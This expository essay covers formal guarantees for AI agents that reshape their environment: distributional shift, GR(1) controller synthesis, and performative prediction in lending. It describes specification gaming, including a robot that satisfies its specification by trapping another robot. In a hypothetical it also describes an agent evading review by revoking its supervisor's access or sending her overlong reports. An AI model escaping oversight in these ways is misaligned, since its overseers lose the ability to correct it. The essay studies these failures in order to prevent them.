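# Guarantees for AI agents that change their own environment and overseers

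## What a behavioural guarantee claims, and what an agent can change about it

A behavioural guarantee is a claim that an AI agent's behaviour will satisfy a stated property in every environment of a stated class, either with certainty or with a stated probability. Engineers have long made such claims successfully about device drivers and aircraft controllers, partly because these systems interact with their surroundings through a narrow, well-understood interface. Guarantees are harder to make for AI agents that advise people, drive among them or work under their supervision, because these agents' actions affect their later inputs and can also change their supervisors and those supervisors' incentives. A guarantee that holds in the original environment may therefore fail, or become empty, once the agent has changed that environment.

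Suppose a developer tests a writing assistant on requests that users made last year and certifies that at least 85% of its drafts are good enough to use. After release, the drafts are good enough that people who used to bring it routine emails start to bring it delicate ones, which it handles less well. Other people get used to its style and send drafts that they would have rewritten a year earlier. The assistant hasn't changed, and neither has its score on last year's requests, but that score no longer reflects what this year's users ask for or what they accept.

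Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, works through a case of this kind with invented numbers. A hundred users each ask a model for a routine email that reschedules a meeting. Users who get an unusable draft leave. Those who get a usable but generic draft make another routine request, and those who get an excellent one return with something difficult, such as a message raising a concern about the team's direction. Li compares two models that both write usable drafts for 90% of routine requests. On difficult requests, the weaker model succeeds 30% of the time and the stronger one 70%. The stronger model writes excellent drafts for 80% of routine requests and the weaker one for 10%, so in the second round the stronger model faces 80 difficult requests and 10 routine ones, while the weaker model faces 10 difficult and 80 routine. Second-round success is 72.2% for the stronger model and 83.3%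 for the weaker. A certificate of at least 85% success would hold for both models in the first round and fail for both in the second, and the stronger model would miss it by more. Li does cite laboratory experiments in which people changed their prompts in response to a model's answers and became less willing to use a model after seeing it make mistakes.

### The parts of the claim

Written out, a behavioural guarantee has this form:

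> For every environment *e* in class *E*, the agent running in *e* satisfies property *P*.

The agent is a policy, a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far. The property *P* is a condition on the whole course of events. It may require that something bad never happens, that something good eventually happens, or that the agent's total reward stays within some distance of the best achievable (a "regret bound"). It may also require corrigibility, an agent's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting, deceiving or manipulating its overseers, the people entitled to correct it or shut it down. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) gives a typical safety version: every state the agent can reach, under any policy it might generate, lies inside a safe set. The paper warns that proving this may be intractable, or may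 succeed only vacuously. An agent vacuously satisfies a specification of the form "if A then G" by making A false.

What a verifier needs to know depends on whether *P* is about the agent's outputs or about what happens afterwards. "The assistant never prints a credit card number" is a claim about outputs, and a verifier can in principle check it without knowing anything about users. "The assistant's advice never leads to someone being hurt" is a claim about outcomes. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that nobody can verify a claim about outcomes without a world model, meaning a mathematical description of how the agent's outputs affect the world. Their proposal makes every guarantee relative to such a model.

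The class *E* is the set of environments, including the people in them, in which the claim is supposed to hold. The claim is a guarantee because it covers every environment in *E*, while a test report covers only those somebody tried.

In the probabilistic version, the probability that the agent violates *P* is at most some number δ in every environment of *E*. This probability reflects randomness in the agent and within each environment, and the bound must hold for each environment separately. A bound on the average across environments is much weaker, since an average failure rate of 1% is compatible with certain failure in one environment out of a hundred. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) counts both the certain and the probabilistic version as guaranteed safety by design, and lists verifiable models of how AI systems affect their environment among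 the things researchers still need to develop.

Probabilistic guarantees depend on assumptions that an agent can invalidate. Suppose two filters each miss 1% of the messages that leak personal data. If their errors are independent, both filters miss 1 leak in 10,000, but if they fail on the same messages, both miss 1 in 100. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) therefore compute upper bounds on the probability of a policy violation that hold however such components are correlated. That caution seems right for an agent that adapts, because a phrasing that gets past one filter may well get past the other.

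Errors in the world model also add up. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand over a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37%. The calculation assumes that ε stays fixed while the agent acts, but an agent that steers the world into situations its modellers never considered raises ε.

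### An environment can already react

None of this requires a new kind of mathematics for environments that respond to the agent. In the general theory of reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, the standard definition already allows it. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, describe interaction in cycles. In cycle *k* the agent takes an action $y_k$ and receives a response $x_k$, which consists of an observation and a reward. The environment is the rule

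$$\mu(x_k \mid z_{<k}\, y_k),$$

that is, the probability of each possible response given the current action and the complete history $z_{<k}$ of earlier actions and responses. A user who asks harder questions after an excellent draft fits this definition, and so does a supervisor who checks less carefully after a month without errors. Li models the user in just this way, as a probability distribution over the next prompt given the conversation so far. A fixed test set fits too, as the special case in which the rule ignores the agent's actions. Ryabko and Hutter remark that prediction is "comparably easy" in that special case.

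Strictly speaking, when an agent "changes its environment", the rule *e* stays the same and the agent's actions determine which parts of it apply. The user who would bring a delicate message after a good experience was that sort of user all along. The certificate for the writing assistant failed because its class *E* contained only users who ask the same things whatever answers they get. The difficulty is therefore in deciding which reactions *E* should include.

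### Too narrow and too wide

A class is too narrow when it leaves out reactions that the agent will cause. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to step in. Its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only under the same conditions. If human drivers grow used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, that conclusion may no longer hold. Long testing does not prevent this problem, because the drivers change their habits after the test, in response to the car's success. Physical surroundings also react to the agent. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) mentions structural fatigue and thermal deformation as feedback that can invalidate the guarantees on a machine's controller.

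Enlarging *E* helps only if it adds the right environments. Suppose the writing assistant's developer tests it on every possible mix of routine and difficult requests. In Li's example, the stronger model does at least as well as the weaker on each of those mixes but still loses the live comparison, because each model brings about a different mix. A claim that one model beats the other on any fixed mix therefore does not carry over to live use, but a minimum success rate does. The stronger model succeeds on at least 70% of requests of either type, so it succeeds on at least 70% of any mix, including the one it causes, where its success rate is 72.2%. This guarantee assumes that a model's chance of success depends only on the current request and that users never change their minds about what counts as usable.

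Verification engineers usually build environment models that include more behaviours than are really possible, so that the set covers whatever the real environment does, as *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) explains. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend doing the same for people. Nobody can write an accurate and readable model of a human being, so the modeller specifies a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier has to check the specification against every one. Unlike a guarantee based on a prediction of what people will probably do, the result still holds when someone does something unexpected, provided that the behaviour is in the set.

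But the set of worlds that a guarantee covers cannot usefully grow without limit. Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of world models ends with the option of having no model and requiring the specification to hold in all possible worlds. Most claims about outcomes cannot be guaranteed under that requirement, because for any action there is a possible world where it leads to disaster. Claims about a policy's merit can become useless too. A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and strictly better in one. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, including the policy of repeating one action for ever. The proof, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) sets it out, gives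 each policy "buddy environments", which reward that policy and punish others. If another policy does better somewhere, the class also contains a buddy environment where it does worse, so no policy is ever ruled out. Pareto optimality was one of the proven virtues of AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs up all computable environments, but in this class it gives no reason to prefer AIXI to any other policy.

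Leike and Hutter also construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a given policy, but gives zero reward forever after the agent first deviates from that policy. An agent that keeps following the policy sees exactly what it would see in an ordinary environment, so it can never learn from experience which of the two it is in.

The tools that an agent can call are also part of its environment, and they raise the same problem in a more practical form. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) considers an agent that can run arbitrary programs on a general-purpose computer. Such an agent could run a harmless program and then, if that program ever finishes, run a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent is safe on a given input requires predicting whether the harmless program will finish, and Turing showed that no algorithm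 can do that for all programs. If the agent's context, values and running time are all bounded, the question becomes decidable but PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Nobody knows an efficient method for solving those. The paper's title is stronger than its theorem, which rules out a procedure that gives the right answer for every agent but not a proof about one particular agent with a short list of simple tools.

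Useful classes lie somewhere between the extremes, and Ryabko and Hutter describe one. The obstacle they identify is the trap, a mistake the agent can't undo. Suppose that in one environment the left door leads to permanent reward and the right door to permanent nothing, and that in another the doors are swapped. No policy does well in both, because the agent must choose a door before it knows which environment it is in, and the choice is irreversible. They therefore restrict the class to environments that allow recovery: after any run of *k* bad actions, an agent that then learns which environment it is in can get back to the best reward level, losing a total amount of reward that becomes negligible relative to *k* as *k* grows. For any countable class of such environments, a single policy achieves the best possible long-run average reward in every one. People do not always allow such recovery;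 in Li's example, a single unusable draft loses the user for good.

### Inputs, people and incentives

An agent can change three things that are relevant to a guarantee. It can change its inputs, for example when an assistant gets harder requests because its drafts are good. It can change the people around it, such as when seeing a false news story makes readers judge it more accurate afterwards. It can also change people's incentives, such as when a user who knows that a recommender learns from clicks skips an article she would like to read because she doesn't want to be shown more like it.

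*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. The paper distinguishes a change in who uses a system from a change in what a given user is interested in, and the two need different repairs. When only the inputs have changed, the developer can collect the new requests and score the system on them by the original standard. When people have changed, that standard may have changed too, because it was based on their approval. Changes in people's incentives are harder still to handle, because people can respond to what they know or guess about a system before it has done anything to them.

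Influence of this sort need not be harmful. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a working collision alarm, which changes its own data for the better because drivers heed it and avoid the crashes it predicts. The worry is a system that improves its score by making people easier to predict. To find out when learning algorithms do this, they built a toy task with two quantities to predict, in which deliberately predicting one badly makes the other easier to predict later. Learners trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this. When an outer loop periodically copied the best-scoring learners over the worst, they often did, although the measure of success had not changed. In a simulated news recommender, the same outer loop produced earlier, faster and larger drift in users' interests. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier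 influence, solved the problem in the toy task but did not work well in the recommender. These results show that changing only the training procedure can turn a harmless side effect into something the system exploits. Because the simulations are small and were built to contain the opportunity, they cannot show how common it is in deployed systems.

Except for the click-avoiding user, everything in these examples reacts to what the agent has done. An environment whose next response depends on the agent's actions so far is action-dependent, and the rule μ describes it completely. A policy-dependent environment also responds to the agent's decision rule itself, for instance because someone has tested a copy of the agent or predicted what it would do. If two agents have identical records but different plans for an emergency that has not yet happened, an action-dependent environment must treat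 them the same. An overseer who has tested both in a simulated emergency may treat them differently. Policy dependence breaks the usual assumption in reinforcement learning that the environment is fixed independently of the policy, as *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) notes. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) list environments that contain copies or trustworthy predictions of the agent as an open problem.

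How useful a guarantee is for an agent that acts on its surroundings therefore depends on what is guaranteed, in which environments (including the people in them), and what the agent can change about its inputs, those people and their incentives. It also depends on what someone would have to add, such as an assumption about the people or a restriction on the agent, for the guarantee to hold after the agent has made those changes.

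## A robot that meets its specification by blocking the other robot

Reactive synthesis builds controllers automatically. An engineer writes down what the controller should achieve, and an algorithm either constructs a controller that provably achieves it or reports that none exists. Few controllers can do their job in every environment, so the engineer also writes down what the controller may assume about its environment. The specification has the form "if the environment satisfies A, the system satisfies G", where A is the assumption and G is the guarantee. A defines the class of environments in which G must hold. A controller that can influence whether A holds may therefore push its environment out of that class, after which the specification no longer requires G.

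Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) compare this in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* to a coach who promises the team's owners a win if no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

The algorithm treats synthesis as an infinite game. In each round the environment chooses its inputs, and the system sees them and responds. A strategy for the system wins if every infinite play that can result from it satisfies the specification. Solving the game takes doubly exponential time for specifications in full linear temporal logic, the usual language for properties of infinite sequences, so engineers often use a fragment called GR(1), "generalised reactivity of rank 1", which takes polynomial time. In this fragment, A and G combine three kinds of condition: how things start, what is true at every step, and what happens infinitely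 often (Cavezza, Alrajeh and György, 2019, *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications*). Conditions on every step are called safety conditions, and conditions on what happens infinitely often are called liveness conditions. A finite log can show that a safety condition has failed, but not that a liveness condition has, because the awaited event might still come.

With liveness assumptions $a_1, \dots, a_m$ and liveness guarantees $g_1, \dots, g_n$, the core of a GR(1) specification is

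$$(\mathsf{GF}\,a_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \mathsf{GF}\,a_m)\ \rightarrow\ (\mathsf{GF}\,g_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \mathsf{GF}\,g_n),$$

where $\mathsf{GF}\,x$ means that *x* happens again and again without end. A controller can satisfy this formula vacuously by seeing to it that $a_1$ happens only finitely often, and by the same logic an agent is perfectly obedient if nobody ever asks it to shut down.

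### Two robots in six cells

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) shows a synthesis tool producing such a controller. Its example is a maze with three columns and two rows. Walls separate the rows in the left and right columns, so the robots can change rows only in the middle column. The robot under this controller starts in the lower right corner and has to visit the upper left and lower right corners infinitely often. A second robot starts in the lower left corner and moves first in each round. Each robot can move at most one step per round, to a free cell.

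If the second robot could move without restriction, it could stop in the middle column and make the task impossible. The specification therefore assumes that the second robot visits the lower left and upper right corners infinitely often. Its exact route doesn't need to be known, because it must eventually leave the middle column to reach those corners.

In the intended strategy, the controlled robot waits in the lower right corner until the other robot has passed through the lower middle cell into the upper row. It then moves to the lower middle cell and waits until the other robot reaches the upper right corner. The upper middle cell is now free, so the controlled robot moves up and then left into its own upper corner. The two robots return by doing the same in the opposite direction, and the cycle repeats forever, so both keep reaching the cells they need to reach.

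Majumdar and colleagues gave this problem to slugs, a GR(1) synthesis tool, and got a different strategy. If the other robot does not set off at once, the controlled robot moves into the middle passage and stays there permanently. This traps the other robot in the lower left corner, with a wall above it and the controlled robot beside it, so it never reaches the upper right. If the other robot does set off at once, the controlled robot lets it pass into the upper row, then crosses to the lower left corner and stays there, so the other robot can never return. In both cases A is false and the specification holds, even though the controlled robot never visits the upper left corner, which was half of its job.

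### Leaving the other robot a way to succeed

Majumdar and colleagues keep the specification and add a requirement on the strategy, which they call non-conflictingness. After every finite history that the strategy allows, the environment must still have some way to continue that fulfils its liveness assumptions. Write $L(f)$ for the set of infinite plays that strategy *f* allows, $L(A)$ for the plays in which the assumptions hold, and $\mathrm{pfx}$ for the set of all finite beginnings of such plays. The requirement is then

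$$\mathrm{pfx}(L(f)) = \mathrm{pfx}(L(f) \cap L(A)).$$

This means that every opening that can occur under *f* can be continued under *f* to a play in which the assumptions hold. The strategy from slugs violates this condition as soon as the robot has parked, because the other robot can then never return to its corner.

An ordinary specification classifies each execution as good or bad on its own. Non-conflictingness can't be defined that way because it depends on what could have happened but didn't. Suppose the other robot stops in the upper middle cell and never moves again. A robot with the intended strategy waits below it forever, and so does a robot built to stay in the lower middle cell no matter what. Their logs are identical however long they run, but the first robot would have moved on once the other one reached its corner, while the second would have blocked the way down permanently.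 To tell them apart, a verifier needs the strategy itself or the whole tree of plays that could result from it. Logicians call this kind of property a branching-time property, and this one has the form "from every reachable state, some path leads to the assumed event". An engineer therefore can't add it to G as another clause and run the ordinary algorithm, and a tester can't establish it from logs of good behavior.

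Majumdar and colleagues changed the algorithm instead. To solve a game, a GR(1) algorithm repeatedly recomputes sets of states until they stop changing, at which point it has reached a fixed point. The usual algorithm nests three such computations inside one another, like loops in a program. With a single assumption and a single guarantee, it accepts a state as winning on any of three grounds:

- the guaranteed event occurs there, and the system can force the play to remain among winning states;
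- the system can force the play into a state that already counts as closer to the guaranteed event;
- the assumed event does not occur there, and the system can force the play into another accepted state.

The blocking robot qualifies on the last ground, because a robot that blocks the other one forever always has another such state to move to. The algorithm may also give the same rank to a state from which the system can force the guaranteed event and a state from which it can only prevent the assumed one. A controller that picks its moves by rank will then not favor the first state over the second.

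A fourth fixed point, inside the other three, adds a condition to the last ground. The state must also have at least one possible move, by either player, that leads closer to the guaranteed event. The computation starts from the states where the event occurs and works outwards, so each state it adds has a finite path to the event. The controller follows these paths, so it cannot block the other robot permanently.

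This keeps a path to the guarantee open, whereas non-conflictingness keeps a path to the assumption open. The proof connects the two by requiring that every play that fulfils the guarantees also fulfils the assumptions. The maze doesn't meet this requirement, because the controlled robot could go back and forth between its corners while the other robot stays in the upper right. In such cases the engineer adds the missing events, here the other robot's visits, to the controlled robot's goals. This doesn't change when the original implication holds, because "if A then G" and "if A then both A and G" are true in exactly the same cases.

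For symbolic algorithms, which handle whole sets of states at once, the extra computation does not raise the order of the worst-case running time. With *d* alternating fixed points and *n* states, the time grows as $n^{\lceil d/2 \rceil}$, so the exponent is two whether *d* is three or four. For an algorithm that goes through the states one by one, Majumdar and colleagues' bound is worse than the classical one, though they conjecture that a better method would close the gap.

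In their experiments, the new algorithm was about ten times slower. On a maze of 3 columns and 20 rows, the usual algorithm took 21 seconds and returned a strategy with 64 states, while the new one took 201 seconds and needed 5,799 states. But the usual algorithm blocked the other robot in every version of this maze. The researchers then let the other robot move two steps at a time and jump over the controlled one, so that the controlled robot couldn't block it. With this change, the usual algorithm needed 3,926 states for a maze of the same size. Its earlier strategies seem to have been small because parking in the other robot's way is much simpler than taking turns.

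### What the condition leaves open

Non-conflictingness keeps the other robot able to run its errand, but doesn't ensure that it will. If the other robot never moves, the controlled robot waits forever, and the specification still holds vacuously because A is false. The condition rules out only those failures of A that the system itself makes unavoidable.

The ability can also exist in the model but not in practice. Majumdar and colleagues point out that they assume a "maximally flexible" environment, one that can use any path the system leaves open. Suppose the other robot has reached the upper row and must return to the lower left to recharge its battery before it can continue. The controlled robot, following the intended strategy, stays in the lower middle cell until the other robot reaches the upper right. The model still includes a way for the other robot to continue, but it can't do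 so with an empty battery.

Non-conflictingness also covers only liveness assumptions. For safety assumptions, GR(1) synthesis has a partial safeguard, which Bloem and colleagues illustrate with a system that must grant every request in the next step. The assumptions are that the environment keeps making requests and never repeats one before receiving a grant. If the system never grants anything, the environment must break one of these assumptions after its first request, by either repeating the request or no longer making any. The stricter reading of "if A then G" that GR(1) tools use rules this strategy out, because the system must keep its safety guarantees for as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions, and here the system breaks its guarantee first. If the guarantee is only that every request *eventually* receives a grant, the system never breaks it at any particular step,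 so never granting anything satisfies the specification again. Non-conflictingness does exclude the strategy in this second case, because after one ungranted request the environment has no permitted way to make another and so cannot fulfil the assumption that requests keep coming.

### Other remedies

Bloem and colleagues judge synthesis methods by four goals. A system should be correct, meaning that it fulfils G whenever A holds. It should not be lazy. For example, an air traffic system designed for fewer than 100 simultaneous arrivals should not stop serving planes altogether when 100 arrive at once. It should never give up, but try to fulfil G even where a hostile environment could prevent it. And it should cooperate by allowing or helping the environment to fulfil A. Their verdicts on some of the methods they survey follow.

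| Method | Correct | Not lazy | Never gives up | Cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain "if A then G" | yes | no | no | no |
| Strict reading used for GR(1) | yes | no | no | partly |
| Robust synthesis | yes | yes | no | no |
| Best-effort strategies | yes | no | yes | no |
| Handover to a human | partly | no | yes | no |
| Assume-guarantee synthesis | yes | no | no | yes |
| Synthesis for rational players | no | partly | partly | yes |

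No method in the survey meets all four goals. Robust synthesis limits how badly the system may fail in proportion to how badly the environment fails, which helps once A has failed but does not stop the system from making it fail. With handover to a human, the controller watches for signs that the environment is behaving adversarially and calls an operator in good time. That works only if the operator responds, and Bloem and colleagues advise being sceptical of assumptions about human operators.

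Assume-guarantee synthesis comes closest to preventing blocking. It builds both components together and requires that the pair meet both specifications. Each component must also still meet its own specification if the other is replaced by any different program that meets the same specification as the one it replaces. This rules out parking in the other robot's corner, because the other robot could not then meet its specification. However, a solution may not exist even where two particular programs would work well together. Synthesis for rational players avoids this problem by assuming that each component has a known goal and plays an optimal strategy for it. Its guarantee is weaker, because it can fail when a component departs from the predicted strategy, even if that component still meets its own specification.

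An engineer can also check the assumptions before building anything. *Synthesizing nonanomalous event-based controllers for liveness goals* (D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues, 2013) proposes a test called assumption compatibility, which requires that the environment be able to fulfil A whatever the system does. If A passes, every controller that the algorithm might return is assumption-preserving, meaning it never prevents the environment from fulfilling A. To run the test, an engineer swaps the two players' roles and checks whether the environment has a winning strategy for A. *Discrete Event Controller Synthesis*, the documentation of the synthesis tool MTSA, lists a command for this. Bloem and colleagues call the condition rather strong. The original maze fails it because the robot can block the other one, even though a non-blocking strategy exists and Majumdar and colleagues' algorithm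 finds it. The version with the jumping robot passes. Few useful assumptions are likely to pass for an AI agent with wide powers over its surroundings.

### When the assumption fails in use

Even a system that leaves A possible has to handle the case where A turns out to be false. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (2026) describes a method that computes in advance an optimal strategy for each subset of the assumptions that the environment might fulfil. At run time, the method monitors which assumptions the environment does fulfil and mixes the strategies accordingly. The number of subsets doubles with every added assumption, so ten assumptions give 1,024 subsets.

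*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) describes a method that rewrites the specification after a failure. In one case, an arbiter gives two devices access to a shared bus. It must eventually grant every request, never grant both devices access at once and grant nothing while it is switched off. The specification assumes that the arbiter is always on, but then someone switches it off. An earlier repair method dropped both this assumption and the rule against granting access while off. The new method can instead weaken "always on" to "on infinitely often", which keeps all the guarantees.

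Cavezza and colleagues note that engineers who add assumptions to make an impossible specification achievable usually look for the weakest ones that suffice, so that the controller works in as many environments as possible. Georgescu and colleagues prefer the strongest assumptions that fit what has been observed. They argue that a single failure is little evidence of what else may happen, and that weakening the assumptions too much now can force the engineer to give up guarantees after the next surprise. In all five of their case studies, the method found a revision that kept every guarantee and was preferable to deleting formulas. For a mine pump controller, it examined more than 4,500 candidates to find one, and they consider it too slow to use while a system is running.

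This kind of repair has a gap when the agent can cause the failure itself. The record that triggers the repair contains only the environment's moves, so it does not show whether the system provoked them. If the system had driven its environment out of A, the repair would weaken A in the system's specification. The record is also finite, so it can never contradict a liveness assumption, and no log of the parked robot would trigger a repair.

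### An illustration with a supervisor

In an example that comes from none of these papers, let A be "the supervisor keeps reviewing the agent's work" and G be "the agent eventually corrects every error that a review finds". As a liveness assumption, A means that reviews never stop for good. The agent can meet the specification "if A, then G" by correcting errors. It can also meet it by making A false, either by revoking the supervisor's access to its files or by sending her reports so long that she gives up.

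Non-conflictingness forbids permanently revoking her access, because no later review would then be possible. It permits the long reports, because she could still read them, just as the robot with the empty battery could in theory have driven on. To exclude them, the modeller would have to build her limits into the game, for example by specifying that she has two hours a day and cannot review a report that takes longer to read. Always producing reports that take more than two hours to read would then count as blocking.

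A also holds if she reviews the work only once every ten years. A deadline, such as one review a week, would rule that out, and anyone could see from a log when a review was missed. But "at least one review in every week" is a safety assumption, and non-conflictingness, as Majumdar and colleagues define it, would not prevent the agent from causing her to miss a review.

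## A lender whose predictions change its borrowers

A lender that predicts which applicants will default can affect who defaults, because charging a higher interest rate to applicants who look risky makes their loans harder to repay. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls predictions "performative" when they change the outcome they are about. The robot in the maze made an assumption about its environment false by blocking the other robot, whereas a lender changes its borrowers by degrees. A guarantee about the lender's predictions therefore depends on how strongly borrowers react when the model changes.

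### The distribution map

Machine learning usually assumes that all data come from one fixed distribution, and the goal is to find the model with the lowest average error on it. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model. Deploying a model with parameters θ produces a distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ of applicants and outcomes. The function $\mathcal{D}$, called the distribution map, describes the environment, so a class of environments here is a class of distribution maps. The lender normally doesn't know the map and can observe $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ only by deploying θ and collecting data.

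Such a map can describe reactions to a lender's actions as well as reactions to its decision rule. A borrower who defaults because of a high interest rate is reacting to an action, while one who closes two credit lines before applying, because she has heard that the model counts them, is reacting to the rule. In Perdomo and colleagues' credit-scoring simulation, borrowers weigh a better score against the difficulty of changing their features. Their best choice is to shift each changeable feature in proportion to the weight the model gives it, and they shift further when changes are easier. But as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, the environment in the basic map reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed, so the map can't represent a borrower who is still in debt because of last year's model.

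The sensitivity L limits how strongly the environment reacts. For every pair of models θ and θ′,

$$W_1(\mathcal{D}(\theta), \mathcal{D}(\theta')) \le L\,\|\theta-\theta'\|,$$

where $W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the least work that it takes to reshape one distribution into the other. If L is 0, borrowers ignore the model altogether.

A lender might then want either of two things. A performatively optimal model has the lowest average loss on the data that it produces itself, a quantity that Perdomo and colleagues call the performative risk. A performatively stable model is the best one for the data its own deployment produces:

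$$\theta_{\text{opt}} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{\text{stable}} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

In the first formula the data change with θ, while in the second they are fixed at what the stable model produces. A lender that retrains a stable model on new data gets the same model back. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that stability is also easier to check. The lender needs only the data from one deployment to check stability, but it would have to know how well every other model would perform on the data each would produce to certify an optimum.

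### A coin that partly follows the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which can stand for two groups of borrowers. Let X be +1 for the riskier group and −1 for the safer one. The model predicts a default probability of ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + LθX. The term μX reflects the gap between the groups that exists regardless of the prediction, and LθX is what the prediction adds. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 otherwise).

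If μ = 0.1, L = 0.3 and the lender predicts 50% for everyone, 60% of the riskier group and 40% of the safer group default. A model fitted to those data has θ = 0.1, but deploying it moves the default rates to 63% and 37%. The next model therefore has θ = 0.13, and the one after that has θ = 0.139. The sequence approaches the stable value μ/(1 − L) ≈ 0.143, while the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2L) = 0.25.

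| Model | θ | Predicted default rates | Actual default rates | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for all | 0 | 50% / 50% | 60% / 40% | 0.2500 |
| Fitted to the old data | 0.1 | 60% / 40% | 63% / 37% | 0.2340 |
| Stable | 0.143 | 64.3% / 35.7% | 64.3% / 35.7% | 0.2296 |
| Optimal | 0.25 | 75% / 25% | 67.5% / 32.5% | 0.2250 |

The stable model predicts both default rates correctly, while the optimal model is 7.5 percentage points off in each group. The optimal model still has the lower risk because its exaggerated predictions push the groups' default rates further apart, and outcomes are easier to predict when default rates are far from 50%. The unavoidable part of the squared error, which comes from the spread of the outcomes, is 0.2296 under the stable model and 0.2194 under the optimal one. The optimal model's prediction errors add only 0.0056.

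The lender therefore does best by making its borrowers more predictable. In the riskier group, 7.5 more borrowers per 100 default than if the lender had predicted 50% for everyone. Of the four models, the one with the lowest error has the largest influence, so a low error rate measured after deployment doesn't show that a model's influence was harmless.

### When retraining settles

Many organisations respond to shifting data by retraining: they fit a new model to the data that the current one produced, deploy it and start again. Perdomo and colleagues proved a condition under which this converges. It involves two properties of the loss. Strong convexity γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. Smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change. Let G(θ) be the model that the lender gets by retraining on $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$.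 Then

$$\|G(\theta)-G(\theta')\| \le \frac{L\beta}{\gamma}\,\|\theta-\theta'\|.$$

Changing the deployed model by one unit moves the data by at most L, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most Lβ. Because the loss has a curvature of at least γ, this moves its minimum by at most Lβ/γ. If L is below γ/β, each round of retraining brings any two starting models closer together, and the lender converges to a unique stable model wherever it starts. In the coin example, β and γ are both 2, so Lβ/γ equals L, and each round removes 70% of the remaining distance.

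Convergence slows as L approaches γ/β. The theorem guarantees that the lender's model gets a thousand times closer to the stable model within 10 rounds when Lβ/γ is 0.3, and within 70 rounds when it is 0.9. These figures assume the lender sees the whole distribution in each round. With finite samples, the models only settle near the stable one.

Retraining can fail if any of the conditions is missing. Suppose the model predicts a single number θ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is always 0 if θ is at least ½ and always 1 if it is less. Each retraining moves θ to the other side of ½, so θ alternates between 0 and 1 forever and no stable model exists. This happens because the map from θ to the outcome jumps at ½. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, mention a real jump of this sort. Public schools often help students whose predicted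 chance of graduating is below a cutoff, and researchers found a discontinuity in graduation rates at the cutoff in Wisconsin. Retraining can also fail if the loss has no curvature. With a loss that is linear in θ, even a tiny L can make retraining swing between the two ends of the allowed range.

A lender could try to satisfy the condition by penalising large parameters, which raises γ. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that this may remove the equilibria worth finding, because a strong penalty changes the objective the model is trained to optimise.

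Perdomo and colleagues also proved that every stable model is close to every optimal one when the loss is strongly convex and changes with the data at a rate of at most $L_z$. The distance between them is at most $2L_zL/\gamma$. In the coin example this bound is 0.6, although the two models are only about 0.107 apart. The bound limits how much predictive performance a lender loses by choosing a stable model over an optimal one, and it contains no term for the effect on borrowers.

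### Prediction sets for borrowers who react

In the preprint *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) ask for a stronger guarantee at the stable point. They want the lender to give a set of possible outcomes that contains the true one with a stated probability. Conformal prediction is the standard way to produce such sets, and it works with any predictive model.

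Suppose a lender predicts how many days late each borrower's last payment will be. It takes 99 finished loans that it didn't use for training and sorts them by how many days off each prediction was. The 90th smallest error is 12 days, so for a new borrower with a predicted delay of 20 days, the lender gives a range of 8 to 32 days. If the new loan comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. There is therefore a 90% chance that its error is among the 90 smallest, which would put the true delay within the range.

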